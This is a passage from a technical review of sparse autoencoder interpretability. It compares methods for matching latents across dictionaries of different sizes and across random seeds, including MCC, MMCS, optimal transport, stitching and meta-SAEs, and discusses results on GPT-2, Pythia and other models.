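The algorithm pairs every latent in the smaller dictionary with another latent, even when the match is poor. In one comparison by Paulo and Belrose, it paired a latent for abbreviations in US Supreme Court citations with a latent for fragments of words, often in non-English text, at a cosine of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose therefore computed one matching from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent at a cosine of at least 0.7.

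EleutherAI, their research group, explained in a blog post on these experiments that a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. The threshold thus filters out unreliable pairings. It isn't based on an estimate of how similar two latents should be if they represent the same feature, and the cases above show that such an estimate would depend on how each dictionary divides the feature.

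Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a score without a threshold. For dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $m_A$ and $m_B$ latents, they define the mean correlation coefficient as

$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(j,k)\in M} \lvert d_j \cdot d'_k \rvert, \qquad n = \min(m_A, m_B)$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings with $n$ pairs. Despite the name, it averages decoder cosines and does not use activations. The absolute value means that two opposite directions count as a perfect match. When both dictionaries come from separate training runs of the same SAE design, Song and colleagues call the score PW-MCC, where PW stands for "pairwise", and with more than two runs they average it over all pairs.

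The score measures how close two dictionaries are to being identical up to reordering and rescaling of their latents. Reordering and rescaling can't turn one latent into three, so splitting counts as inconsistency by definition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of consistency, such as one based on subspaces, may suit some purposes better.

One-to-one matching between dictionaries of different sizes always leaves some latents in the larger one without a partner. If the smaller dictionary has 768 latents and the larger has 1,536, at least half of the latents in the larger one have no partner. If the larger has 98,304, at least 99.2% have none. These minimums depend only on the dictionary sizes, so they hold even if every latent in the larger dictionary is a piece of a latent in the smaller one.

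The MCC formula avoids this penalty by averaging over the size of the smaller dictionary, but then the surplus latents are not scored at all. Suppose one dictionary has 768 latents and another has 1,536. The larger one might split each of the 768 latents in two without changing its direction, or it might keep all 768 and add 768 for entirely new features. In both cases the MCC is 1 and half of the larger dictionary is unmatched, so neither number distinguishes splitting from new features.

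A surplus of latents also lowers agreement between dictionaries of the same size. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data built from 80 known directions, eight of them active at a time. The MCC between an SAE and the known directions was 0.95, but between two SAEs it was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to ambiguity about which latents to learn, since several can match one true direction about equally well. The two scores also average over different sets of latents, because the comparison with the known directions includes only the best 80 latents of each SAE, while the comparison between SAEs pairs all 160. Low agreement between the SAEs was therefore compatible with each one recovering nearly all the true features.

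Both scores fell when the dictionary was too small. With 80 latents for 800 directions, the MCC against the true directions was 0.75 and the PW-MCC between runs was 0.60. A low PW-MCC can therefore result from too many latents or too few, and with real networks researchers have no list of true directions to help them determine which.

### Letting latents share a partner

Mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS, drops the one-to-one restriction. Each latent in one dictionary takes its nearest neighbour in the other, and the score is the average of these cosines:

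$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{j=1}^{m_A}\max_{k}\; d_j \cdot d'_k$$

MMCS is less sensitive to splitting. If all 768 latents split in two without changing direction, every latent in the larger dictionary has a neighbour in the smaller one with a cosine similarity of 1. But because several latents can share the same neighbour, MMCS can also overstate how much two dictionaries have in common.

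One dictionary might have ten latents, one for punctuation and nine for other things. Another might have twenty, eleven of which divide punctuation more finely and have nearly the same direction as the first dictionary's punctuation latent. If the other nine have nothing in common with the first dictionary, punctuation is the only content the two dictionaries share.

One-to-one matching finds one shared pair, which is 10% of the small dictionary and 5% of the large one. If we instead match each latent in the large dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the small one, all eleven punctuation latents count as shared, or 55% of the large dictionary. Matching in the other direction still gives 10%. Researchers who reported only the 55% would conclude that most of the features converge, even though all the matches come from a single broad concept.

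Between dictionaries of equal size, it has made little difference so far whether latents are matched to their nearest neighbours or one-to-one. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents had the same cosine with their nearest neighbour as with their one-to-one partner, and the share counted as common hardly changed. Suvorikova and colleagues compared small SAEs with 64 latents, trained on the same data and differing only in their seeds. The average decoder cosine was 0.44 for nearest neighbours and 0.41 for one-to-one partners. The choice of similarity measure mattered far more, since about 1% of latents had a neighbour at 0.7 or above by decoder cosine, compared with about 30% by activation cosine.

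The two pairing rules give nearly equal results for dictionaries of the same size, but not for ones of different sizes. When one dictionary has many times more latents than the other, most of its latents must either share a neighbour in the smaller dictionary or have none.

### Agreement by chance

Choosing the best match among many candidates gives a positive score even when nothing matches. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The probability that a normally distributed number exceeds its mean by $t$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $m$ candidates, the largest should be near the value of $t$ at which this probability is $1/m$, which is $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. The best cosine expected by chance is therefore about

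$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. The formula gives 0.13 for a dictionary of 768 random directions and 0.17 for one of 98,304 (the exact averages are closer to 0.11 and 0.16). MMCS would therefore rise by about 0.04 as the dictionary grew, with no increase in shared content. This rise is too small to affect matches counted at a threshold of 0.7, which random directions in 768 dimensions would almost never reach. Chance similarity matters more in spaces with fewer dimensions. For the SAEs with 64 latents in 64 dimensions, random directions would already give an average of about 0.3, so a nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.44 is only about 0.14 above chance.

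Real dictionaries differ from this baseline because their directions are not random. Activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, so decoder directions tend to crowd into part of the space. If 98,304 directions effectively occupied 200 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.34 instead of 0.17. Splitting adds to the crowding by producing groups of latents with similar directions. Two dictionaries can then have moderately high cosines because their directions are concentrated in the same region, even if they share no particular features.

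One check on the random baseline requires only the decoder. Suvorikova and colleagues note that in a dictionary much larger than $d$, the mean squared cosine between different latents cannot fall below about $1/d$, and that it reaches this minimum only if the dictionary uses all dimensions equally. A higher value is a warning that the baseline is too low. The check does not detect splitting, though, because a dictionary with 128 copies of each of 768 perpendicular directions would also reach the minimum.

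In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the random baseline for MMCS from the statistics of the largest of many cosines. The predicted values were within 0.03% of those measured on random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then reported the agreement between seeds as a multiple of this baseline.

The main experiment used a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The SAEs' reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the training data). At that point, their decoder directions agreed no better across seeds than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs and levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline of about 0.30. Liu found the same lag between reconstruction and agreement in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language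 models.

Training dictionaries of different sizes for the same number of steps could make unfinished training look like an effect of size. In one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective dimensionality of the activations. At first, dictionaries above a certain size seemed to stop agreeing, but with enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline at every size.

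Agreement can also be temporarily too high. Some training procedures reset latents that have stopped firing. In Liu's experiment, resetting them raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of SAEs trained without resets. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure.

Calibration corrects for the number of candidates and the dimension of the space, but not for granularity. A random dictionary has no feature families, so the baseline does not account for the extra matches that occur when many narrow latents share one broad neighbour. The baseline also rises with dictionary size, so a constant multiple of it is a slightly higher cosine in larger dictionaries.

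### Dividing a latent among several partners

Optimal transport allows a latent to have several partners but limits how much each partner can count. The classic problem is to fill a set of holes from piles of earth with the least total work. Suvorikova and colleagues treat the latents in one SAE as piles and those in the other as holes.

The size of each pile or hole is the latent's energy, its mean squared activation when decoder directions have length 1. Dividing by the total gives weights $a_j$ for one SAE and $b_k$ for the other, each set adding up to 1. Splitting a latent does not inflate its weight, because the energies of the parts add up to that of the original. The cost of moving weight from latent $j$ to latent $k$ is

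$$c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho(j,k))$$

which is 0 for latents with proportional activations and 2 for latents that never fire together. The transport plan $P$ is a table in which $P_{jk}$ is the amount moved from $j$ to $k$. Its rows must add up to the weights $a_j$ and its columns to the weights $b_k$. Among all such tables, the method chooses the one that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

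The right-hand term penalises plans that differ from spreading each latent's weight over all latents in the other dictionary in proportion to their weights. This penalty, scaled by $\varepsilon$, makes the solution unique and smooth enough for statistical analysis. Without it, the problem reduces to one-to-one matching if the dictionaries are the same size and all latents have equal weight.

The sum $\sum c_{jk}P_{jk}$ measures how much the dictionaries differ overall and can be broken down by latent. The fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$'s weight that the plan assigns to latent $k$.

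For example, a punctuation latent's energy might be divided among latents for commas, full stops and question marks in the proportions 50, 40 and 10. If we compare only these four latents, the plan must divide the punctuation latent's weight among the other three in the same proportions. All four are then matched, and none of the three parts counts for more than its share of the energy.

The plan also recovers the right amount of absorption. In the earlier example, the parent feature is on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so the separate latents have energies of 0.25 and 0.05. After absorption, the parent latent has 0.20 and the child latent has 0.10, because the child latent now carries both features. The optimal plan moves 0.20 from the old parent latent to the new one and the remaining 0.05 to the new child latent. That 0.05 is a fifth of the parent's energy, which matches the fraction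 of the parent's inputs that the child latent took over.

The transport plan can show which latents form a family, but the total cost still counts differences in granularity as disagreement. The cost is 0.59 for a latent split into two equal parts and 0.85 for one split into three, on a scale where complete disagreement is 2. In the absorption example, the average cost is 0.33 even though both SAEs reconstruct every input identically. Using decoder cosines in the cost would reduce it to zero for a split that preserves the direction, but not for absorption.

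### Transport in trained SAEs

Suvorikova and colleagues first tried the method on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. They trained five SAEs with 64 latents each, changing only the seed, and compared them on stories about animals and stories about families. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for families. The difference is small, but it appeared in all ten pairs of SAEs, and in all 190 pairs when the researchers extended the experiment to 20 seeds. Agreement between two fixed dictionaries therefore depends partly on the text used to compare them.

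Changes in the latents' energies between topics accounted for 64% of that difference, and changes in which latents fired together accounted for the rest. When all latents were weighted equally, the difference between topics was no longer statistically clear.

In one partial match, both latents fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second's weight, because the second had about 1.8 times as much energy. A broad latent and one of its parts would produce this pattern, and a one-to-one score would record it as either a match or a miss.

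They then trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and the larger TinyStories-33M. The difference between topics did not generalise. With ten seeds at the smaller size, it was indistinguishable from zero in all three models. More consistently, latents with little energy caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The latents that carried about half the energy contributed 16–29% of it, while those that carried the last tenth contributed 28–40%.

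The high-energy group contained only 2 to 16 latents, depending on the model, and many of them fired on punctuation and common function words. Energy weights prevent a split latent from being counted many times, but they also let a handful of very active latents make up half the comparison. Fragmentation and a real difference in content would each make the low-energy latents match less closely, and the experiments do not separate these explanations.

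The results also depend on $\varepsilon$. On TinyStories-1M, the transport cost between an SAE and itself should be zero, but at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ it was about 0.38, because the penalty spreads weight across latents that don't match. Suvorikova and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.10$ for the larger models. Even then, when they compared a Pythia SAE with itself, only 28–29% of the weight from each latent went to its identical copy, compared with 77–81% for GPT-2. Some of the apparent sharing between latents can therefore come from the method.

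Their confidence intervals measure the uncertainty from sampling documents, and they can fail when rare documents matter. In a simulation where each sampled document had a 0.5% chance of being of an influential type, most samples of 64 documents included none of that type, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 27.5% of the time. This is a concern for large dictionaries, where many latents fire on rare text.

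The exact results for splitting and absorption also assume that the family is compared in isolation. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, and even a latent with no counterpart must have all its weight matched to other latents, at a high transport cost. Suvorikova and colleagues also compared trained SAEs only when their dictionaries were of equal size. The method permits unequal sizes, but they did not test it where one dictionary is many times larger than the other, which is where splitting should be most common.

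## What changes when only the dictionary size changes?

Leask and colleagues trained their eight GPT-2 SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents from 768 up to 98,304. All eight used the same 300 million tokens of web text and the same sparsity penalty, but L0 rose from 35 to 40 in the first doubling, so a less sparse code may explain part of the improvement at that step. They also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

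The mean squared error fell with every doubling of the dictionary size, but by less each time. It went from 2.72 to 2.22 in the first doubling and from 1.21 to 1.14 in the last. The extra latents could lower the loss by covering content that the smaller SAE left out, or by describing the same content more sparsely.

### Adding one latent at a time

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can copy a latent from the larger SAE, including its encoder and decoder weights, and add its term to the smaller SAE's sum. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it supplied something the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already represented that content and now adds it twice.

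A short calculation shows how much has to be missing. Let $r$ be the part of an activation vector that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Adding a latent with activation $f$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d\cdot r)$$

This is negative only if $d \cdot r$ is greater than $f/2$, so the smaller SAE must be missing more than half of what the latent adds.

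Trying every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their decoder cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7. On Gemma, the effect of adding a latent changed sign at a lower similarity, so they set the threshold at 0.4.

The formula may explain why the thresholds differ. Suppose one latent in the smaller SAE has cosine $c$ with $d$ and fires on the same inputs as the new latent, at the best possible strength. It then covers a share $c^2$ of the new latent's contribution, and adding the new latent changes the error in proportion to $2c^2 - 1$. The error therefore falls if $c$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, and rises if $c$ is above it. If $k$ mutually perpendicular latents each have cosine $c$ with $d$, together they cover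 $kc^2$, and the threshold drops to $1/\sqrt{2k}$, which is 0.50 for two latents and about 0.41 for three.

One would therefore expect a threshold of 0.4 if about three latents in the smaller Gemma SAE typically share the content of one latent in the larger, though other differences between the models could also explain it. Either way, a cosine of 0.5 meant different things in the two models, so a study that uses a threshold of 0.7 everywhere may count latents as new when they add nothing.

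### How much was new in the first doubling

An earlier post by two of the same researchers gives the counts behind the GPT-2 threshold. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, added each of the 1,536 latents separately to the SAE with 768:

| Highest cosine with the smaller SAE | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

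By the cosine rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) are novel. The post's summary says about 35%, and Bussmann and colleagues later said one-third, but neither figure matches these counts.

Half of the larger SAE's latents would be novel if it had kept all 768 old latents and used the rest for new content, and none would be if it had only divided old content more finely. The result is much closer to half. By this rule, the larger SAE has 879 latents for roughly what 768 covered before, so only 111 of its 768 extra latents went to finer divisions.

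Sorting by the error instead gives a different share, with 909 latents, or 59%, lowering the error when added. The two tests classify 80% of latents the same way, and nearly all the disagreements are the 281 latents that lowered the error despite having a close neighbour. Some of these may refine an old concept and also represent something the smaller SAE lacked. Others may have nearly the same direction as an old latent but fire on inputs where it did not, as happens with absorption. Bussmann and Leask called both the threshold and the choice of decoder cosines somewhat arbitrary.

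The rule was more reliable for latents without a close neighbour, 96% of which lowered the error. The latent for "make sure", the example from the first section, was closest to a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of only 0.35. As in that example, the smaller SAE did worse on average on the inputs where the 657 novel latents fired. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7, so ordinary variation between runs would account for only about 6% of latents being classed as novel.

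Adding all 657 new latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the new latents account for a little over half of the difference. The rest comes from replacing the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's reconstruction latents.

Bussmann and Leask also merged dictionaries of several sizes. They started with the smallest SAE and moved up in size, adding only latents whose cosine with everything collected so far was below 0.7. The collection reached 1,425 latents after the second SAE, 10,485 after the fifth and about 40,000 after the seventh. The share of latents that passed hardly fell over this 64-fold increase in SAE size, from 43% at the first step to an average of 42% over the next three and 40% over the two after that. The merged dictionary of about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better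 than the single SAE with 98,304, but merging raised L0 steeply. At 10,485 latents, L0 was already 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

A cosine below 0.7 shows only that no single earlier latent is close. Several earlier latents together may still cover the same content, so this steady share does not necessarily reflect a steady supply of new content.

### Feature families across sizes

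Reconstruction latents can't simply be added to the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for the latents they resembled. They linked a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger if the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors exceeded the threshold. Each connected group of latents is a feature family, and a swap replaces the family's latents from the smaller SAE with those from the larger.

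The simplest families have one latent from each SAE. For example, both SAEs had a latent for the word "with", and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Other families have one latent from the smaller SAE and two or more from the larger, which is feature splitting. But some latents in the larger SAE were linked to several in the smaller. Composition can explain this, but splitting alone can't, because it would give each new latent only one parent.

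The groups also depend on the threshold. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, each combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with its colour and its shape, so a threshold of 0.7 puts all fifteen latents in one family, while 0.75 leaves nine apparently novel latents that add no information. Links can form chains, so two perpendicular latents can belong to the same family because both resemble a third.

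When Leask and colleagues swapped families into the smaller SAE one at a time, most swaps slightly increased the error, and nearly all reduced L0. When they added the novel latents first and then made the swaps in sequence, the swaps on average reduced both error and L0. The larger SAE's latents were trained together, which may be why they worked better once more of them were present. The drop in L0 suggests that these families mostly represent content the smaller SAE already captured, but with fewer active latents.

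Leask and colleagues moved smoothly from one SAE to the next by adding and then swapping latents, through four doublings of dictionary size on GPT-2 and one on Gemma. Matching latents one to one would have counted many of the family members as mismatches, even though a swap left most of the reconstruction intact.

### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues looked for composition directly with the second SAE mentioned earlier, which is trained to rebuild each decoder direction from a few reusable parts. They call it a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. Their main meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active for each direction.

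One of those 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents correspond to science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German words and places, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Some decompositions are less tidy. For example, a latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

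To check that the parts were meaningful, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write short descriptions of latents and meta-latents. They showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a loose connection in topic was often enough to identify the right one. The test therefore shows that the parts are related to the latent, but it doesn't show that the latent is only their sum.

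The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. This is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain less than a tenth of another random direction in the same space. The remaining 45% could have several causes:

- The "Einstein" latent may contain a component specific to Einstein. Only a few latents would use such a component, so a dictionary with one meta-latent for every 21 directions has little reason to learn it.
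- More of its parts may be shared with other latents, but the meta-SAE had too few meta-latents, or too few active at once, to represent them.
- Some of the direction may come from noise in the original SAE's training.

If latents were only combinations of a few shared parts, a large enough meta-SAE would explain them completely. Under absorption, part of a latent would remain unexplained. In the earlier example, the parent feature makes up half the squared length of the absorbed child latent's direction, so a meta-latent for the parent would explain 50% of it. Einstein is always German-born and a scientist, so the Einstein latent could have absorbed both of these general features while keeping a direction of its own. The 55% figure fits this account, but it also fits pure composition with an inadequate meta-SAE.

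The parts resemble what a small dictionary learns. Many meta-latents had directions close to those of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. Much of what the larger dictionary represents as a separate latent is therefore present in the smaller one, spread over several latents.

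The 0.7 rule tends to miss this. If four perpendicular parts share the explained 55% equally, each has a cosine of about 0.37 with the latent. In the SAE with 3,072 latents, the closest directions to "Einstein" have cosines of 0.39, so the rule would classify the "Einstein" latent as novel. But by the stitching formula, adding a latent slightly increases the error if the smaller SAE already covers 55% of that latent's contribution. A typical latent in the larger dictionary may be close to the border between new and old content.

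The counts that support the cosine rule come from the smallest pair of SAEs, where the dictionary only doubled. They don't show that the rule works equally well between SAEs with 3,072 and 49,152 latents, where composition could be more common.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) tried to make latents harder to decompose by changing the training objective. He trained a meta-SAE alongside a main SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large, and penalised the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. With the best settings, a measure of how much latents fire together fell by 7.5%, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. An ordinary SAE of the same size had one latent for "too", whereas the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The penalty therefore changed how finely the SAE divided this word, even though the dictionary size stayed the same.

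A stronger penalty made both the error and the joint firing worse than in the ordinary SAE. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing directions apart even where they shared real structure in the data. If so, some of what a meta-SAE finds comes from the network's activations rather than the pressure for sparsity.

### A chemistry model, layer by layer

Stitching identifies which of the larger SAE's latents are new. One can also check which of the smaller SAE's latents survive in the larger one. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) did this in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* for a small transformer that generates molecules written as strings of characters. They trained SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on each of the transformer's six layers, and counted a latent as recovered if its nearest neighbour in a larger SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

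| Layer | 2,048 in 4,096 | 2,048 in 8,192 | 4,096 in 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 47% | 23% |
| 1 | 79% | 72% | 82% |
| 2 | 68% | 49% | 74% |
| 3 | 58% | 38% | 65% |
| 4 | 45% | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 35% | 27% | 53% |

Varadi and colleagues emphasised the recovery of over 80% and took it as a sign that early layers rely on features largely independent of dictionary size. But that figure comes from only one comparison in one layer, and recovery in the first layer was among the lowest.

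In every layer except the first, fewer latents survived a fourfold increase in dictionary size than a doubling. The losses suggest that the larger SAEs replaced or altered old latents instead of only adding new ones, as splitting and absorption would.

The average cosines support this for the later layers. When the dictionary doubled from 4,096 to 8,192 latents in layer 5, the average nearest cosine was 0.86 and 53% of latents were above 0.9. Even if that 53% all had a cosine of 1, the rest must average at least 0.71. The rest have changed direction, but most still have a similar latent in the other dictionary. Varadi and colleagues suggest splitting as one explanation but did not test it.

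In layer 0, the average was only 0.41, and the latents that failed the test must average between 0.23 and 0.26, compared with 0.17 for random directions. Most of them therefore have no counterpart in the larger SAE, even approximately. The early activations may vary too little to train so many latents, and latents that rarely or never fire (dead latents) would keep nearly random directions. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which trained SAEs on a model that outlines structures in medical images, found that the largest dictionaries had both more splitting and a much higher share of dead latents. When a dead latent has no match, that is not evidence about granularity or the network's features.

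Sparsity may have differed along with dictionary size in this comparison, because Varadi and colleagues adjusted the sparsity penalty for each layer to reach an L0 between 10 and 50. Their formula uses decoder directions, although a table caption mentions activations. The random baselines, between 0.15 and 0.17, fit the formula, since they are about what decoder directions would give in the model's 512 dimensions.

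### Size compared with other settings

Experiments on layer 8 of GPT-2 compared the effect of dictionary size with that of other training choices. The SAEs had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents, and a latent counted as matched if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the closest one in the other SAE exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Comparison | Share of latents matched |
|---|---|
| 3,072 latents, found in an SAE with 12,288 | 89% |
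| 12,288 latents, found in an SAE with 3,072 | 26% |
| 3,072 latents, different seed | 83% |
| 12,288 latents, different seed | 55% |
| 12,288 latents, 16 active at once compared with 64 | 43% |
| 12,288 latents, different training text | 6–29% |

A latent from the small SAE was more likely to have a match in an SAE four times as large than in a second small SAE with a different seed. The share of large-SAE latents with a match in the small SAE was low mostly because the large SAE has more latents. About 3,100 latents in the large SAE matched about 2,700 in the small one, so few of the small SAE's latents had several near-copies. The other 9,100 latents in the large SAE either covered new content or were too far from the small SAE's directions to count as matches.

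Changing the training text had the largest effect. The lowest figure, 6%, came from comparing an SAE trained on simple children's stories with one trained on a broad collection of web pages, books and code. The network was the same in every case, but an SAE trained only on children's stories would not be expected to learn latents for code. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is therefore informative only if both were trained on the same text.

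The effect of a larger dictionary also depends on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons to work out whether certain groups of bits contained an odd number of ones, a task with few meaningful features. The SAEs' dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a strong enough penalty, the number of features the SAEs found levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty at least ten times weaker it kept rising at every size, which the paper attributes to splitting. The strongest penalty suppressed the features altogether. Two studies that both double the dictionary size could therefore see different amounts of splitting because their penalties differ.

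### Finer division and wider coverage

In the GPT-2 experiments, larger dictionaries divided or recombined some of the old content and also covered content that smaller ones left out. The evidence for wider coverage is strongest in the first doubling, where the smaller SAE reconstructed text worse when the novel latents fired. The evidence for finer division comes from the families, which a researcher can swap with little loss, and from the meta-SAE, which rebuilt much of the larger dictionary from parts that resemble a smaller dictionary.

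The exact proportions are uncertain because the share of novel latents in the first doubling is 43% or 59% depending on the test, and at larger sizes the cosine rule may count combinations of old latents as new. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

The likely cause of a failed match also depends on which dictionary contains the unmatched latent. If a latent in a small dictionary has no counterpart in a much larger one trained on the same network and text, the cause is more likely to be splitting, absorption or a poorly trained latent than lack of room. If a latent in the large dictionary has no counterpart in the small one, the large dictionary may have divided a feature more finely, or the small one may be missing that content. The error check used for "make sure" can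 distinguish these two cases.

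## How much do dictionaries of the same size differ between random seeds?

Two SAEs with the same dictionary size can learn different latents when they start from different random weights, but estimates of how much they differ vary widely. Leask and colleagues found a close counterpart for 94% of latents in one pair of GPT-2 SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found one for only 30% of latents in SAEs trained on a larger model.

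### Two seeds, then nine

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth-layer MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%.

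The version published in 2026 keeps these figures from the 2025 preprint. An earlier EleutherAI blog post reported 53% instead of 42% for the same layer, dictionary size, number of training tokens and threshold. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the number of active latents affects the result and may have differed.

The threshold alone does not explain the low figures. The cosines of matched pairs fell into a high group and a low group, with fewer pairs in between. When EleutherAI dropped the threshold and required only that the two matchings agree, more than 30% of latents still had no counterpart in SAEs with 131,072 latents.

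With more seeds, a latent has more chances to have a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. (The blog post had reported 35% with three.) The share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero. But eight comparisons can't distinguish a latent that never reappears from one that rarely does. If a latent reappears in one run out of twenty, the chance that all eight other runs lack it is $0.95^8$, or about two in three.

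The latents found in all nine SAEs mostly fired often, and the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart in the other SAEs. A rare latent has few training examples, so its direction may be poorly determined. This doesn't explain the many latents without counterparts that fired more often than shared ones. EleutherAI took these as evidence of splitting or absorption, with each run dividing common concepts differently.

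Many orphans also had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and use the description to predict which passages would activate it. Latents shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but one orphan, which fired on "the" and other common words in legal and formal text, scored 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. The most similar latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would want.

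### Is absorption the main cause?

Paulo and Belrose then varied the training settings. Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M but lower in the early layers and the final layer.

They used these trends to argue that absorption is not the main reason for the disagreement. If it were, overlap should fall whenever absorption rises. The trends they had in mind are these:

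| Change in training | Overlap between seeds | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Falls | Rises |
| More active latents | Falls | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises | Rises |

Only the first row fits absorption as the cause. The second row depends on how one reads their statement that absorption increases "when sparsity is decreased". Literally, this means absorption rises with more active latents, which would support the explanation they reject. The argument works only if "sparsity" means L0 here. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with a lower L0, which supports that reading.

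The evidence for the third row is weaker. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and measured absorption with SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption, but the trend was not consistent.

Even if all the trends are right, absorption could still play a large role. Longer training also brings latents closer to their final directions, which could raise overlap by more than extra absorption lowers it. Two runs can also have a lot of absorption without disagreeing if they absorb the same cases. If each run absorbs a given case independently with probability $q$, the chance that the two runs treat it differently is $2q(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is one half and falls to zero when every case is absorbed.

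Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, but they cautioned that the available test may not suit SAEs trained on MLP outputs, as theirs were. Researchers developed the test mainly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The table therefore combines overlap in one set of SAEs with absorption in others.

The argument also leaves out splitting and composition. Allowing more active latents can increase the number of good solutions, as the earlier example of coloured shapes showed, which would lower the overlap between seeds even as absorption falls.

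### Ninety-six runs of one SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

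On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This means that about 75% of latents would have a match in a typical second run, so the figure can be compared with the 42% for Pythia. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none, and far more were in the first group.

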